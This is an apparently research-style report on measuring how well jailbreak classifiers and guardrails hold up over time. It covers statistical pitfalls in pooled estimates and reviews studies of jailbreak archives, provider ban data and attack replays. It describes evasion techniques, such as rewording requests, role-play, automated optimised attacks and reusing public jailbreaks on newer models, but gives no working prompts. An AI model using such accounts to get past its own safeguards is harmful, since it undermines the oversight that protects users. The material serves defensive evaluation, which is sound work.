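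The pooled figure is high because each wave is weighted by its number of unscreened successes, which gives wave 1 half of the total weight and wave 3 a fifth. The imbalance grows during a rollout because fewer accounts remain eligible for later waves. Suppose a fourth wave brings a style of attack that the classifier never stops, when only 500 accounts are still eligible and their risk is 4% with or without the classifier. The pooled estimate drops only from 65% to 62%, even though the classifier no longer works against current attacks.

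"Average effectiveness" is also ambiguous. The plain average of 90%, 60% and 10% is 53%, but the average weighted by the number of eligible accounts is 71%.

Benz and colleagues found a milder version of this problem in real data. Assuming a constant effect, they estimated that surgery patients lost 19.8 percentage points more of their body weight over three years than they would have without surgery. When they let the effect vary with the date of surgery, the estimate fell from 27.4 points in January 2005 to 18.3 in December 2011. Both the patients and the operations had changed. Average body mass index at surgery fell from 47.5 to 43.8, and surgeons increasingly performed sleeve gastrectomy, which had an estimated effect of 16.3 points, instead of gastric bypass, which had an estimated effect of 23.1 points.

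The constant estimate was much less misleading for each operation separately. The three-year effect of sleeve gastrectomy showed no clear trend, and that of gastric bypass changed little after the first 20 months. Similarly, if a classifier reliably stops one style of jailbreak but hardly ever stops another, its overall effectiveness could fall as attackers moved to the second style, even if its effectiveness against each style stayed the same. A provider that grades successes by style could check for this before concluding that the classifier has become worse.

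### The weights in a regression coefficient

The 65% at least comes from known weights. Most published analyses instead report a regression coefficient, and if the effect varies, the regression chooses the weights. Gervasoni and colleagues worked out what they are for one common type of regression. If the only differences are between trials, the weight of trial j is

eligible accounts in trial j × p<sub>j</sub> × (1 − p<sub>j</sub>)

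where p<sub>j</sub> is the probability that an eligible account gets the classifier when the trial starts. The product p<sub>j</sub> × (1 − p<sub>j</sub>) is largest when p<sub>j</sub> is 50% and close to zero when nearly every account is in the same arm. This makes sense if the effect is constant, because a trial with very unequal arms contains less information about it. If the effect varies, the weights favour some waves for reasons that have nothing to do with what the provider wants to know.

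Suppose the provider in the three-wave example screens 5% of eligible accounts in wave 1, 20% in wave 2 and 50% in wave 3. The weights are 475, 960 and 500, and the regression estimates that the classifier lowers the risk by 1.14 percentage points. If the provider instead screens 50%, 20% and 5%, with the same numbers of eligible accounts, the weights are 2,500, 960 and 95, and the estimated reduction is 1.60 points. The classifier and the attacks are the same in both cases, so the estimates differ only because of the rollout schedule.

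When the regression also adjusts for account characteristics, the same rule applies to each kind of account. Accounts whose assignment was hardest to predict get the most weight, and accounts that stay unscreened for longer are counted more often. With ordinary least squares, the standard method for linear regression, the coefficient is a true average of the effects only if the outcome model is correct or the probability of treatment is a linear function of the characteristics. Otherwise, it includes an extra error term. Logistic regression is more common in these studies, and it generally has no formula for recovering the weights.

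Gervasoni and colleagues repeated their simulation with an effect of 1 in the first trial and 2 in the second. The average effect was 1.5 when the trials were weighted equally and about 1.41 when they were weighted by the number of eligible people. The pooled regression gave 1.36 on average. Its 95% confidence intervals contained 1.5 in only 0.3% of runs and 1.41 in 66%. In a second design, where nobody could join after the first trial, the regression gave 1.22 and its intervals never contained the correct value of 1.5. The intervals were about as narrow as with a constant effect, so an analyst would not have noticed the problem from their width.

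### Averages with stated weights

Gervasoni and colleagues propose choosing the average first and the statistical model afterwards. They define three averages of the trial effects θ<sub>1</sub> to θ<sub>T</sub>, where T is the number of trials and each θ<sub>j</sub> is the average effect among people eligible for trial j:

- **Uniformly weighted effect:** (θ<sub>1</sub> + … + θ<sub>T</sub>) ÷ T, so every trial counts equally.
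- **Eligibility-weighted effect:** (n<sub>1</sub>θ<sub>1</sub> + … + n<sub>T</sub>θ<sub>T</sub>) ÷ (n<sub>1</sub> + … + n<sub>T</sub>), where n<sub>j</sub> is the number of people eligible for trial j.
- **Baseline-adjusted effect:** the equal-weight average after recalculating each trial's effect for the mix of people in the first trial.

The uniformly weighted reduction in risk across the three waves is (1.8 + 1.2 + 0.4) ÷ 3 = 1.13 percentage points. The eligibility-weighted reduction is (10,000 × 1.8 + 6,000 × 1.2 + 2,000 × 0.4) ÷ 18,000 = 1.44 points. The reduction in the current wave is only 0.4 points, so both averages are around three times too high as estimates of present protection. To calculate effectiveness, the analyst can average the risks in each arm and then take one minus their ratio. Eligibility weights give 65% again, and equal weights give 42.5%.

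The baseline-adjusted effect matters when the mix of people also changes between trials. Gervasoni and colleagues give the example of a treatment that has an effect of 2 in healthier patients and 1 in sicker ones. Five of the ten patients in the first trial are healthier, as are four of the five in the second. The average effect therefore rises from 1.5 to 1.8, although the treatment works no better for either group. The uniformly weighted effect is 1.65, the eligibility-weighted effect is 1.6 and the baseline-adjusted effect is 1.5.

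A provider usually could not calculate the baseline-adjusted effect in this form, because it requires every account to have been present at the first trial, and new accounts join every week. The provider could standardise to another fixed mix of accounts, but the result would still average over old and new attacks.

### Entries instead of accounts

Eligibility weighting also counts an account once for every trial it enters. *From Cumulative Weights to Marginal Density Ratios* (Ke, Cui and colleagues, 2026) gives every eligible entry equal weight in its pooled estimate and states that its target population consists of entries into trials rather than individuals.

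The difference can be large during a rollout. In the earlier example, the provider switched the classifier on every Monday for 40% of the remaining suspicious accounts and 10% of the remaining ordinary ones. Over 14 weekly trials, a suspicious account would enter 2.5 trials on average and an ordinary one 7.7, ignoring accounts that succeed or close. With equal numbers of both at the start, ordinary accounts would make up about three quarters of the entries. If the classifier stops casual users but not persistent attackers, the pooled estimate would overstate how well it works across the provider's actual mix of accounts.

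Wiener, Latour and colleagues (2026) measured this kind of discrepancy in a simulation in *Comparing causal estimands from sequential nested versus single point target trials*. They modelled a drug for primary biliary cholangitis, a chronic liver disease, in 5,000 cohorts of 5,000 people. At the first visit, 25% of people had severe disease, and severity could only increase after that. In one set of simulations, the drug multiplied the two-year risk of death, liver transplant or hospitalisation for liver failure by 0.5 in people with mild disease and by 0.9 in people with severe disease.

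The benchmark was a single randomised trial of everyone at the first visit. In the nested trials, people who did not start the drug at the first visit could enter again a year later, in one version only if a laboratory test suggested that they needed treatment. These are the results after adjustment for confounding:

| Population | Share with severe disease | Risk ratio | Reduction in risk |
|---|---|---|---|
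| Everyone at the first visit (true value) | 25% | 0.70 | 30% |
| All entries in the nested trials | 33–44% | 0.73–0.77 | 23–27% |
| Treated entries only | 60–70% | 0.81–0.84 | 16–19% |
| All entries, standardised to the first-visit mix | 25% | 0.71 | 29% |

The drug looked less effective in the nested trials because the later entries included more people with severe disease, whom it helped least. The estimate for treated entries differed even more from the single trial's, because doctors in the simulation treated severe cases more often. When the drug worked equally well whether or not disease was severe, every adjusted estimate was 0.70. Wiener and colleagues call the discrepancy a bias relative to the single trial, but each estimate was correct for the entries it covered.

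Standardising removed the discrepancy but made the estimates less precise. The nested trials that everyone untreated could re-enter had standard errors 10–20% smaller than the single trial's before standardising, and about the same afterwards. Part of the precision gained by pooling had come from including a different mix of people.

For a safeguard, the bias could go in either direction. Patients in the simulation got sicker over time, whereas bans and early screening of suspicious accounts would tend to leave a less risky group. Wiener and colleagues also note that their correction works only if researchers have recorded the characteristics that change the treatment's effect, and if that effect doesn't depend on the time since a person's first entry. A new attack wave violates the second condition because June's accounts still face June's attacks, even after an analyst reweights them to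 match January's.

### Odds ratios that drift on their own

Even if the classifier's effect is constant, some measures of it change when the mix of accounts changes. The odds ratio is the most common example. Odds are the risk divided by one minus the risk, so a risk of 80% means odds of 4, and a risk of 20% means odds of 0.25. Suppose a classifier divides every account's odds of a successful jailbreak by four, and that half of the accounts in each arm belong to persistent attackers:

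| Accounts | Risk if unscreened | Risk if screened | Odds ratio | Risk ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persistent attackers | 80% (odds 4) | 50% (odds 1) | 0.25 | 0.63 |
| Casual users | 20% (odds 0.25) | 5.9% (odds 0.0625) | 0.25 | 0.29 |
| Both together | 50% (odds 1) | 27.9% (odds 0.39) | 0.39 | 0.56 |

The odds ratio is 0.25 in each group but 0.39 for both together. The arms have the same mix of groups, so there is no confounding. The pooled odds ratio differs because odds grow faster and faster as the risk approaches 100%, so converting the average of two risks to odds does not give the average of the two odds. By contrast, the overall risk ratio lies between the two groups' risk ratios, and the overall reduction in risk (22.1 percentage points) equals the average of the two groups' reductions (30 and 14.1).

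Statisticians call a measure collapsible if the overall value is a weighted average of the group values in this way. *On the collapsibility of measures of effect in the counterfactual causal framework*, by Huitfeldt, Stensrud and Suzuki (2016), gives weights that work for any risk difference or risk ratio and shows that no such general weights exist for the odds ratio. Hazard ratios are also noncollapsible. According to *Rothman diagrams* (2023), noncollapsibility moves an estimate towards no effect but never past it, so it cannot make a useful classifier look harmful.

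However, it can create a false trend. As *Conditional average treatment effect estimation with marginally constrained models* (2022) explains, the overall odds ratio moves closer to 1 as the groups' untreated risks differ more. If bans removed all the persistent attackers in the example, the overall odds ratio would fall from 0.39 to 0.25. The classifier would appear to have improved, even though it had always divided every account's odds by four.

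Gervasoni and colleagues produced this drift in a simulation of five successive trials. They randomised the treatment and kept its true odds ratio at 2.72, but made people more alike over time in an unobserved risk factor. The estimated odds ratio rose from trial to trial towards 2.72. When they repeated the simulation with a continuous outcome and measured the difference in means, which is collapsible, the estimates stayed stable.

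They also analysed records of intensive care patients to see whether switching to narrower-spectrum antibiotics affected survival in hospital. The first trial included 241 patients, and the second, a day later, included the 160 who were still eligible. The odds ratio for survival was 1.68 in the first trial and 5.7 in the second, and the pooled estimate was 2.53 (confidence interval 1.33 to 4.82). Their own estimators, converted to the same scale, gave values from 1.01 to 1.22, and all their confidence intervals included 1. An analyst who reported only the pooled odds ratio would have concluded that the switch greatly improved survival.

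Noncollapsibility probably explains only part of this. Risk differences are collapsible, yet a pooled linear regression estimated that switching raised survival by 11.9 percentage points, compared with 1.3 to 4.1 for the other estimators. Gervasoni and colleagues suspect that the pooled outcome model was also wrong. Chance may also have contributed to the jump from 1.68 to 5.7, since only 33 patients switched in the second trial and the interval for its odds ratio ran from 1.68 to 19.37.

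The drift should be small in most safeguard studies, because odds and risks are nearly equal when successes are rare. With unscreened risks of 8% and 0.4% instead of 80% and 20%, the overall odds ratio in the example would be 0.257 instead of 0.39. The drift could matter more where successes are common, as in a study of known attackers or large business customers. The remedy in either case is to convert the results into risks for a stated population, as Keogh and colleagues do for hazard models. But Gervasoni and colleagues cite a review of trial emulations in which 30 of 38 studies reported noncollapsible measures such as odds ratios or hazard ratios.

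### Choosing an average for a decision

Which estimate a provider needs depends on what it is deciding:

| Decision | Suitable estimate | Value in the three-wave example |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the classifier was worth its cost over the whole period | Eligibility-weighted reduction in risk | 1.44 percentage points |
| Whether this type of classifier copes with a typical wave, large or small | Uniformly weighted reduction in risk | 1.13 percentage points |
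| Whether it outperforms another classifier tested on different accounts | Effect in each wave, standardised to one mix of accounts | Depends on the mix |
| Whether to retrain it or add another safeguard now | Effect in the latest wave | 0.4 percentage points (10% effectiveness) |

When making the decision about cost, the provider should not multiply the average by the number of entries to estimate how many jailbreaks were prevented, because overlapping trials count some successes more than once.

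To estimate the effect in a typical wave, the provider must choose whether to weight waves or weeks equally. If wave 1 lasted ten weeks, wave 2 three weeks and wave 3 one week, weighting the 14 weekly trials equally would give a reduction of 1.57 points, compared with 1.13 when waves are weighted equally. A long, quiet period with one familiar style of attack would dominate the weekly average.

Classifiers also have to be compared on the same attacks. Comparing one tested in wave 1 with one tested in wave 3 would be unfair even if the accounts were standardised.

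Effectiveness and the reduction in risk can also support different decisions about the same wave. Suppose a new style of jailbreak succeeds in 10% of unscreened accounts and 6% of screened ones. Effectiveness is 40%, down from 90% in wave 1, but the classifier now prevents 4 successes per 100 accounts instead of 1.8, so switching it off would do more damage than in wave 1. The provider would still have good reason to improve it, because the jailbreak succeeds in 6% of screened accounts.

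The estimate for the latest wave will usually be the least precise. If half of the 2,000 accounts in wave 3 got the classifier, there would be about 40 successes in the unscreened arm and 36 in the screened arm, and the 95% confidence interval for effectiveness would run from −40% to 42%. The provider could not tell whether the classifier still had any effect, but it could rule out the pooled figure of 65%.

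## What real conversations and jailbreak archives show about change over time

The waves in that example are invented. How misleading a pooled estimate would be depends on how fast real attacks and safeguards change. The published evidence comes from archives of jailbreaks, public collections of chatbot conversations and companies' own reports. It shows change within months, but no source compares screened and unscreened accounts over the same weeks.

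### A frozen detector

Piet and colleagues assembled 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless prompts dated from February to December 2023. They trained a small language model on the first month of data to tell the two apart, then left it unchanged. The share of jailbreaks it missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5% over the next nine months.

If missed and detected jailbreaks were equally likely to succeed without the detector, its effectiveness per prompt fell from 99.8% to 94.5%. This decline could matter a lot for users who keep trying. If someone made 20 attempts, each with an independent chance of detection, the chance that at least one got past the detector would rise from 4% to 68%. One person's attempts are rarely independent, though, and getting past the detector doesn't guarantee harmful help. Of the jailbreaks that an updated version of the detector missed, 43% produced no harmful reply.

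Piet and colleagues retrained the detector every week, using its own classifications of the latest prompts as labels. With the threshold set so that 0.1% of harmless prompts raised a false alarm, the retrained detector caught 99.7% of jailbreaks over the whole period, while the detector that was never retrained caught 95.8%. Having people label every prompt would also have given 99.7%. Self-labelling did need enough human-labelled data to start from. When people had labelled only the first week of data, weekly retraining caught 97.3% of jailbreaks, monthly retraining caught 95.6%, and no retraining caught 95.5%, all at a false alarm rate of 0.3%.

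Self-labelling works when attacks change gradually, because the detector still detects most of each week's jailbreaks and can be retrained on them. It does not help with kinds of attack that the detector mostly misses. Piet and colleagues tried two kinds of machine-generated attack that were not in their dataset, and the retrained detector flagged only 10% and 14% of the prompts that led to harmful replies. If real attacks drift slowly, pooling trials from neighbouring weeks should do little damage, but pooling across a sudden change of this size could hide an almost complete loss of protection.

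The timeline behind these results is partly simulated. Piet and colleagues made about 3,000 of the jailbreaks from 76 they recovered from archived copies of JailbreakChat, a website where people posted jailbreaks and voted on them. They drew ten at random for each day, half the time favouring those with the most votes, to imitate novices, and half the time those gaining votes fastest, to imitate experienced users. They added a different harmful request to each. The other 900 jailbreaks are real posts from forums and prompt-sharing sites, which they checked by hand.

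Votes measure what people liked on one website, which may differ from what they used. Each jailbreak enters the timeline only on the day its vote total peaked, when it may already have been in use for weeks. The 3,000 examples come from 76 texts, so each text appears about 40 times on average. Real users may reword a jailbreak before trying it, so the retrained detector probably had an easier task than it would in live traffic.

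Piet and colleagues also assume that attackers don't know about the detector or don't try to get around it, unlike the expert testers whom companies pay to break their classifiers. Their study therefore measures how well a detector holds up when attacks change for other reasons, such as updates to the models being attacked. It can't measure any effect of time since screening began, because none of its users faced the detector. The researchers note that testing on providers' own traffic would be most accurate but that privacy restrictions make it infeasible.

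### Less toxic replies after June 2023

*Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking* (Creo, Castro Fernandez and Cebrian, 2025) reached a more optimistic conclusion from 2,224,629 conversations in six public datasets. The user's text scored as toxic in 110,229 of these conversations. In 36,288 of those (33%), the model's text did too, and the paper counts these as successful jailbreaks.

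Toxic language is a poor measure of whether a model gave harmful help. A conversation may count as normal when a user politely asks for weapon instructions and the model politely provides them, while a request for a violent story may count as a successful jailbreak if the model writes it. The 33% is therefore not the success rate needed for a safeguard study.

Creo and colleagues mainly test whether jailbreaks are more complex than other conversations, using measures such as length, variety of vocabulary and predictability. The difference was more than negligible in only 3 of 36 comparisons, and it was small in all three. They conclude that everyday users reach a ceiling in the complexity of their attacks, and that this challenges the idea of an escalating arms race.

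The evidence on change over time comes only from WildChat, because the other datasets have no dates or cover only short periods. The toxicity and complexity of users' messages stayed roughly the same. The model's replies became less toxic in June 2023 and stayed that way, except for a small rise in the last month. The June change had a Cliff's delta of −0.217, on a scale from −1 to 1. Ignoring ties, this means a randomly chosen June reply would be less toxic than a randomly chosen earlier reply about 61% of the time.

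Creo and colleagues attribute both the fall and the later rise to model updates, since OpenAI updated GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 around those times. This is plausible, but a before-and-after comparison cannot establish it, because the users and their jailbreaks may have changed in the same month.

In an invented example, 200 toxic users talk to a model in May and 200 do in June. In May, 100 of them use a jailbreak that works 80% of the time and the other 100 make crude attempts that work 10% of the time, producing 90 harmful replies. In June, only 40 use the effective jailbreak and 160 make crude attempts, producing 48. Harmful replies almost halve, although the model and the number of toxic users stay the same.

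Stable toxicity among users therefore does not show that their attacks stayed the same. User toxicity may not have been very stable either. Its changes averaged −0.04 but had a standard deviation of 0.18, so in some months it may have changed nearly as much as the toxicity of the replies did in June.

A better comparison would use conversations that similar users had with the updated and previous models during the same weeks. It would still estimate the effect of the whole update, which could have changed the model's tone and abilities as well as its refusals.

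### How far the two studies conflict

The studies measure different things, so they appear to disagree about whether safeguards are losing ground. Piet and colleagues keep the defence fixed while the attacks change, whereas Creo and colleagues observe a service on which the defence changes too. For instance, a model might give harmful replies to 10% of jailbreak attempts in January and, by July, to 15% if nobody had updated it or 6% if the provider had. A study of the frozen model would then correctly report a rise, and a study of the live service would correctly report a fall.

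The result for the retrained detector in Piet and colleagues' study fits this explanation, since its performance hardly declined on the same changing jailbreaks used to test the frozen one. Stable complexity is also compatible with changing attacks, because a new jailbreak can be as short and simply worded as the old ones and still differ from those a detector was trained on.

The researchers differ in what they expect next. Creo and colleagues think that defences can stay ahead of everyday users, though they call the balance fragile and warn that published research could give those users more sophisticated attacks. Piet and colleagues expect new techniques to appear over longer periods, and self-labelling would not catch them. Both teams' data are too old to show which expectation is right for the models and safeguards of 2026.

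### A guardrail updated in production

A more recent paper, *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026), describes how the Chinese security company Sangfor Technologies has updated the guardrail it sells since April 2026. The guardrail is a classifier that screens what goes into and out of customers' AI models. When staff confirm that a new kind of threat is getting through, they supply at least 30 examples. AI agents then write about 4,000 training examples, check them and retrain the guardrail on these and material kept from earlier rounds. A new version goes into production if it scores at least 95 on the new threat and loses no more than 5 points on any earlier one.

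Each update took 16 to 24 hours, including about two hours of human work, compared with 40 to 90 hours for the manual process. In two months, the system dealt with 14 of 15 new threats. Staff took over the remaining one, an attack using languages with little training data, after the system failed on it twice.

The paper follows six of these threats through six successive versions. Three are styles of jailbreak and three are kinds of harmful content that the guardrail had not covered. The scores are F1 scores, which run from 0 to 100 and fall both when the guardrail misses harmful text and when it blocks harmless text:

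| Threat | Before its update | After its update | After the sixth update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests rewritten in classical Chinese | 72.7 | 96.7 | 96.2 |
| Misinformation about territorial sovereignty | 24.6 | 99.0 | 99.1 |
| Misinformation about physical harm | 70.0 | 99.2 | 99.2 |
| Help with gambling | 60.0 | 98.6 | 98.2 |
| Role-play | 87.3 | 98.4 | 97.9 |
| Requests in mathematical notation | 68.7 | 97.0 | 97.0 |

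The gains lasted, but they did not carry over well to other styles of attack. After five updates aimed at other threats, the score for mathematical notation had risen only from 58.0 to 68.7. A provider can therefore update a guardrail often and still have weak protection against the next style of attack. The gains carried over better to variants of the same style. On three test sets that the team built from published attack methods, the sixth version scored between 92 and 97, compared with 71 to 82 for the original.

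A guardrail's F1 score can rise without the guardrail preventing more misuse. The original version caught 97.4% of harmful role-play requests but also blocked 66.9% of harmless ones. The version trained on role-play caught 97.7% of harmful requests and blocked 1.7% of harmless ones. Nearly all of the improvement was in false alarms, which the measure of effectiveness does not count. For gambling, the update did improve protection, raising the share of harmful requests caught from 42.6% to 98.9%.

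The low scores before each update are also weak evidence of decay. Ming and colleagues chose threats that had got past the guardrail, so low scores were likely. The guardrail also scored badly on the three kinds of content, which it had never been trained to block. If an analyst added such a category to the outcome halfway through a study, measured effectiveness would fall even if the guardrail's behaviour had not changed.

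The paper tests guardrail versions on fixed sets of prompts and does not follow users, so it can't show how many attempts each threat involved or whether blocked users switched to another style. Sangfor could have learned more by giving each new version to a random half of its customers for the first week while the other half stayed on the old one. It could then have compared the two versions, though it would still have had no comparison with customers who had no guardrail.

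A nested trial of this guardrail would also have to account for frequent updates. If each of the 14 fixes produced a new version, the guardrail changed about every four days, and an account followed for 12 weeks would encounter around 20 versions.

### Linking conversations to users

Public conversation logs rarely show which conversations belong to the same person. Hicke and Tomlinson (2026) compared a sample of 11,905 users of Microsoft's Bing Copilot between April and September 2024 with WildChat-4.8M, an enlarged version of WildChat. Microsoft could identify the Copilot users through logins and cookies, but in WildChat-4.8M researchers have to use a hashed IP address as a proxy for a user.

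After cleaning, the WildChat data contained 2,522,330 conversations from 1,830,631 addresses, an average of 1.4 per address. Someone who changes device or network can appear as several users, and people who share a network can appear as a single user. To reduce the effect of shared networks, Hicke and Tomlinson removed 3,099 addresses that had more than 161 conversations or were associated with more than three countries, states or languages. These made up less than 0.2% of addresses but about a fifth of the conversations. The filter makes sense for a study of typical users, but in a safeguard study it might remove the most persistent attackers.

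Counting one person as several users can also change the estimated effectiveness. In an invented example, every attacker makes ten attempts, each with a 10% chance of success without a safeguard and a 5% chance with it. The risk of at least one success is 65% without the safeguard and 40% with it, so effectiveness is 38%. If each attacker's attempts are spread evenly over five addresses, the risk per address is 19% without the safeguard and 9.8% with it, and effectiveness appears to be 49%. The safeguard looks better because each person's retries are no longer counted together.

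Poor linking would make it even harder to study time since screening began, because an attacker with months of practice who connects from a new address looks like a beginner. In the Copilot data, Hicke and Tomlinson could exclude anyone who had used the service between January and March, so users who appeared from April onwards were probably new. A nested trial could identify new accounts the same way, but this check would work badly with hashed addresses.

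The study also gives a reason to doubt before-and-after comparisons. Copilot users as a group changed noticeably over the six months, but individuals changed little. For example, the complexity of a person's messages rose by 6–10%, while the corresponding population-wide changes were about three times as large. Most of the difference came from new users, who behaved differently from earlier ones. If the same happened on WildChat in 2023, new users could account for part of the fall in toxic replies.

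WildChat is also unusual in who uses it and how. Creative writing made up 21.6% of its least active users' conversations, compared with 3.5% for Copilot's least active users. From September 2024, WildChat contains large bursts of near-identical prompts that look automated, so Hicke and Tomlinson left out the later data. A sudden change in a log like this may come from a single program.

Hicke and Tomlinson's finding that habits rarely change may not apply to jailbreaks, because they studied ordinary tasks and writing habits. Most people may never learn to evade a safeguard, but the few who try have an unusually strong reason to change what they do.

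### What providers publish

AI companies have better records than WildChat, but their public figures are mostly totals. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) gives 11.4 million banned accounts for the first half of 2026, nearly eight times as many as in the half-year before. With the company's earlier reports, the series is:

| Period | Banned accounts | Appeals | Bans overturned | Share of appeals that succeeded |
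|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4% |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 3% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 11% |

These figures do not show that misuse grew eightfold, because Anthropic does not report how many accounts it had in each period, and bans also become more common when detection improves or rules become stricter. About 3.5% of banned users appealed in each of the last two periods, but the success rate of those appeals more than tripled, which may mean that more of the bans were mistakes.

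The definition may have changed too. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2025) mentions only violations of the usage policy, whereas the January 2026 edition adds violations of the terms of service and of the rules on supported regions. This could affect comparisons with earlier periods but not the jump in 2026, because the latest edition uses the same wording as the January one. Bans result from the safeguards themselves, so a rising number could mean that the safeguards are catching more misuse or that there is more misuse to catch.

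A more detailed study has the same difficulty. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They scored each account on the threat the user posed, the model's contribution and the actual or potential impact. The share with a medium or higher risk score rose from 33% in the first half of that period to 56% in the second.

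Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may have contributed to this rise. It could explain all of it. For example, 500 low-risk and 500 higher-risk accounts might misuse the model in each half-year. If Anthropic first caught 200 of the low-risk accounts and 100 of the higher-risk ones, 33% of the banned accounts would be higher-risk. If it then caught 200 and 255, the share would be 56%, with no change in who was misusing the model. The study leaves out everyone the safeguards missed, as does a review that covers only flagged conversations. It also leaves out accounts without enough detail about what the user did.

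OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page lists 126,597 reports to the US National Center for Missing & Exploited Children in the first half of 2026, but no total for bans or jailbreak attempts. OpenAI's child safety report for early 2025 explains that several reports can concern the same user or content, so the total is not a count of people. OpenAI also said in October 2025 that it had disrupted and reported over 40 networks since February 2024. That figure counts the cases the company chose to describe, so it is weak evidence of how common misuse is.

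The case descriptions do show how hard it can be to grade outcomes. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes a banned group that asked ChatGPT to design a system for monitoring public opinion online. The model gave general advice on storing and managing data but no ideas for collecting it. A study would need a rule for whether such a reply counts as a success.

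Classifier tests on live traffic come closer to providing the data required for a nested trial. Cunningham and colleagues obtained their flag rate of 0.05% by running the new classifier on real conversations without letting it block any. A provider that did this for several months could see what the classifier would have caught in each attack wave. However, the published test covers only December 2025, and this kind of test cannot show how people would react to being blocked.

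Users can react quickly to changes they notice. Anthropic reports that the AI company MiniMax, during a campaign to copy Claude's abilities, redirected nearly half of its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of its release. This was an organised campaign, not an ordinary jailbreak attempt, but it suggests that weekly records may be too coarse to show how some attackers respond to a safeguard.

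### Requirements that each source meets

A nested trial needs dated records of real use, a way to follow each user, the date when screening began, unscreened users from the same weeks, and a measure of harmful help. The Copilot data come closest to following each user but contain no information about a safeguard. None of the sources includes an unscreened comparison group.

| Source | Dated real use | Users followed over time | Start of screening known | Unscreened users in the same weeks | Harmful help measured |
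|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Piet and colleagues | Partly; most jailbreak dates are simulated | No | No; nobody was screened | No | No; mainly detection |
| Creo and colleagues | Yes, in WildChat | No | Only the approximate time of model updates | No | Partly; toxic replies |
| Ming and colleagues | Yes, for selected threats | No | Only for the guardrail as a whole | No | No; detection only |
| Hicke and Tomlinson, Copilot data | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
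| Hicke and Tomlinson, WildChat data | Yes | Poorly | No | No | No |
| Guru and colleagues | Yes, for banned accounts | Only until the ban | No | No | Partly; risk scores |
| Anthropic's ban figures | No; half-yearly totals | No | No | No | No |
| OpenAI's published figures | No; totals and selected cases | No | No | No | No |

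## Controlled tests against old and new attacks

A provider can run the same attacks with its safeguard on and off, which gives the unscreened comparison that these sources lack. It can also choose which attacks to run against each version of the safeguard. For example, it can test last year's classifier on this month's jailbreaks, a combination that never occurred in deployment and so isn't in the logs. However, these tests use stored prompts, automated attacks or hired experts instead of ordinary users.

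### Replaying stored attacks

Suppose a provider keeps 1,000 jailbreak attempts from March and 1,000 from September, along with the classifier it used in each month. It runs every attempt on the same model without a classifier, with the March version and with the September version. This table gives invented numbers of successes, with effectiveness in brackets:

| Attacks | No classifier | March classifier | September classifier |
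|---|---|---|---|
| March | 200 | 20 (90%) | 40 (80%) |
| September | 300 | 150 (50%) | 60 (80%) |

Even perfect logs would contain only two of these percentages, 90% for March and 80% for September, so the classifier would seem to have weakened slightly. The replay shows that without the update, the classifier would have dropped from 90% to 50%, and that the update brought it back up to 80%. However, the new version misses twice as many of the March attacks as the old one.

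The share of the ten-point decline that comes from newer attacks depends on which classifier the provider holds fixed. The change in attacks causes a 40-point drop with the March version and no drop with the September version. Reporting all four percentages is therefore better than dividing the decline into two parts. The 40-point drop is the most useful figure for deciding how often to retrain.

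The runs without a classifier are essential for telling whether the blocked prompts would have succeeded. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, attacked two open models protected by seven kinds of safeguard, then replayed 800 of the resulting prompts on each safeguard and on the unprotected model. On one of the models, a detector blocked 514 of the 800 prompts but prevented hardly any successful attacks, because nearly all of them would have failed anyway.

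The model has to stay the same too. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 with the same biological safeguards as its predecessor, so a change in the success rate at that release could have come from the model alone. Some safeguards also depend on the account. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra to adjust its behaviour for users flagged as potentially high risk, so a replay that leaves out the flag would test the wrong behaviour.

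A single run of each attack is not enough. Alotaibi and Ahmed reran 700 prompts with settings that should have produced identical replies, and 6.3% of the replies differed.

The result can depend on which attacks the provider stores. If it keeps only jailbreaks that beat the March classifier, that classifier will score close to zero and any other version will look better. If it keeps only jailbreaks that the March classifier flagged, that classifier will look perfect. A random sample of all attempts avoids both errors. Long conversations are harder to replay, because a user's second message responds to the model's first reply. If the new version replies differently, the rest of the stored conversation no longer makes sense.

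### Attacks that adapt

Attackers adapt to a new safeguard, and stored attacks do not reflect this. One of the detectors that Alotaibi and Ahmed tested blocked 89 of 100 plainly worded harmful requests but none of 300 prompts that an automated search had optimised to get past it.

The strongest safeguard tested was a guard model, a separate AI model that checks prompts and replies. Under one automated attack, 222 of 300 attempts succeeded without the guard model and 9 with it, an effectiveness of 96%. Under a second, 67 succeeded without it and 58 with it, an effectiveness of 13%, even though this attack used about a thirtieth as many prompts. The attacks on protected models started from prompts already optimised against the unprotected one, which gave them an advantage, so 13% is probably too low. But if users had switched from the first kind of attack to the second, replaying the old prompts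 would still have given an effectiveness of 96%.

Old attacks are worth replaying because providers do not always fix them. In *Security Stress Test*, Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026) tested DeepSeek-V4-Pro for FAR.AI, a nonprofit research organisation. The model refused every direct harmful request. But a public jailbreak written for its predecessor, DeepSeek-V3.2, worked on all of them unchanged after about 15 minutes of effort, and replaying it before release would have revealed the weakness.

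Passing such a replay is weaker evidence than failing it. FAR.AI's researchers expect exact copies of public jailbreaks to generally work poorly, because providers block widely circulated texts. A classifier might recognise a stored prompt but miss the same idea in different words, so the provider should also test reworded versions.

### Repeated attempts

A replay can also measure how long a safeguard withstands someone who keeps trying. Topol (2026), in *Quantifying LLM Safety Degradation Under Repeated Attacks Using Survival Analysis*, sent 60 harmful prompts to three small open models. The study repeated each prompt word for word, up to ten times per model, until an AI judge rated a reply as at least partly compliant. It used survival analysis, which studies the time until an event, measured here in attempts rather than days. The method suits such data because it can include prompts that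 never succeeded.

| Model | Prompts still refused after 5 attempts | After 10 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-3 Mini | 57% | 48% |
| Llama 3.2 (3B) | 92% | 90% |
| Qwen3 (4B) | 97% | 93% |

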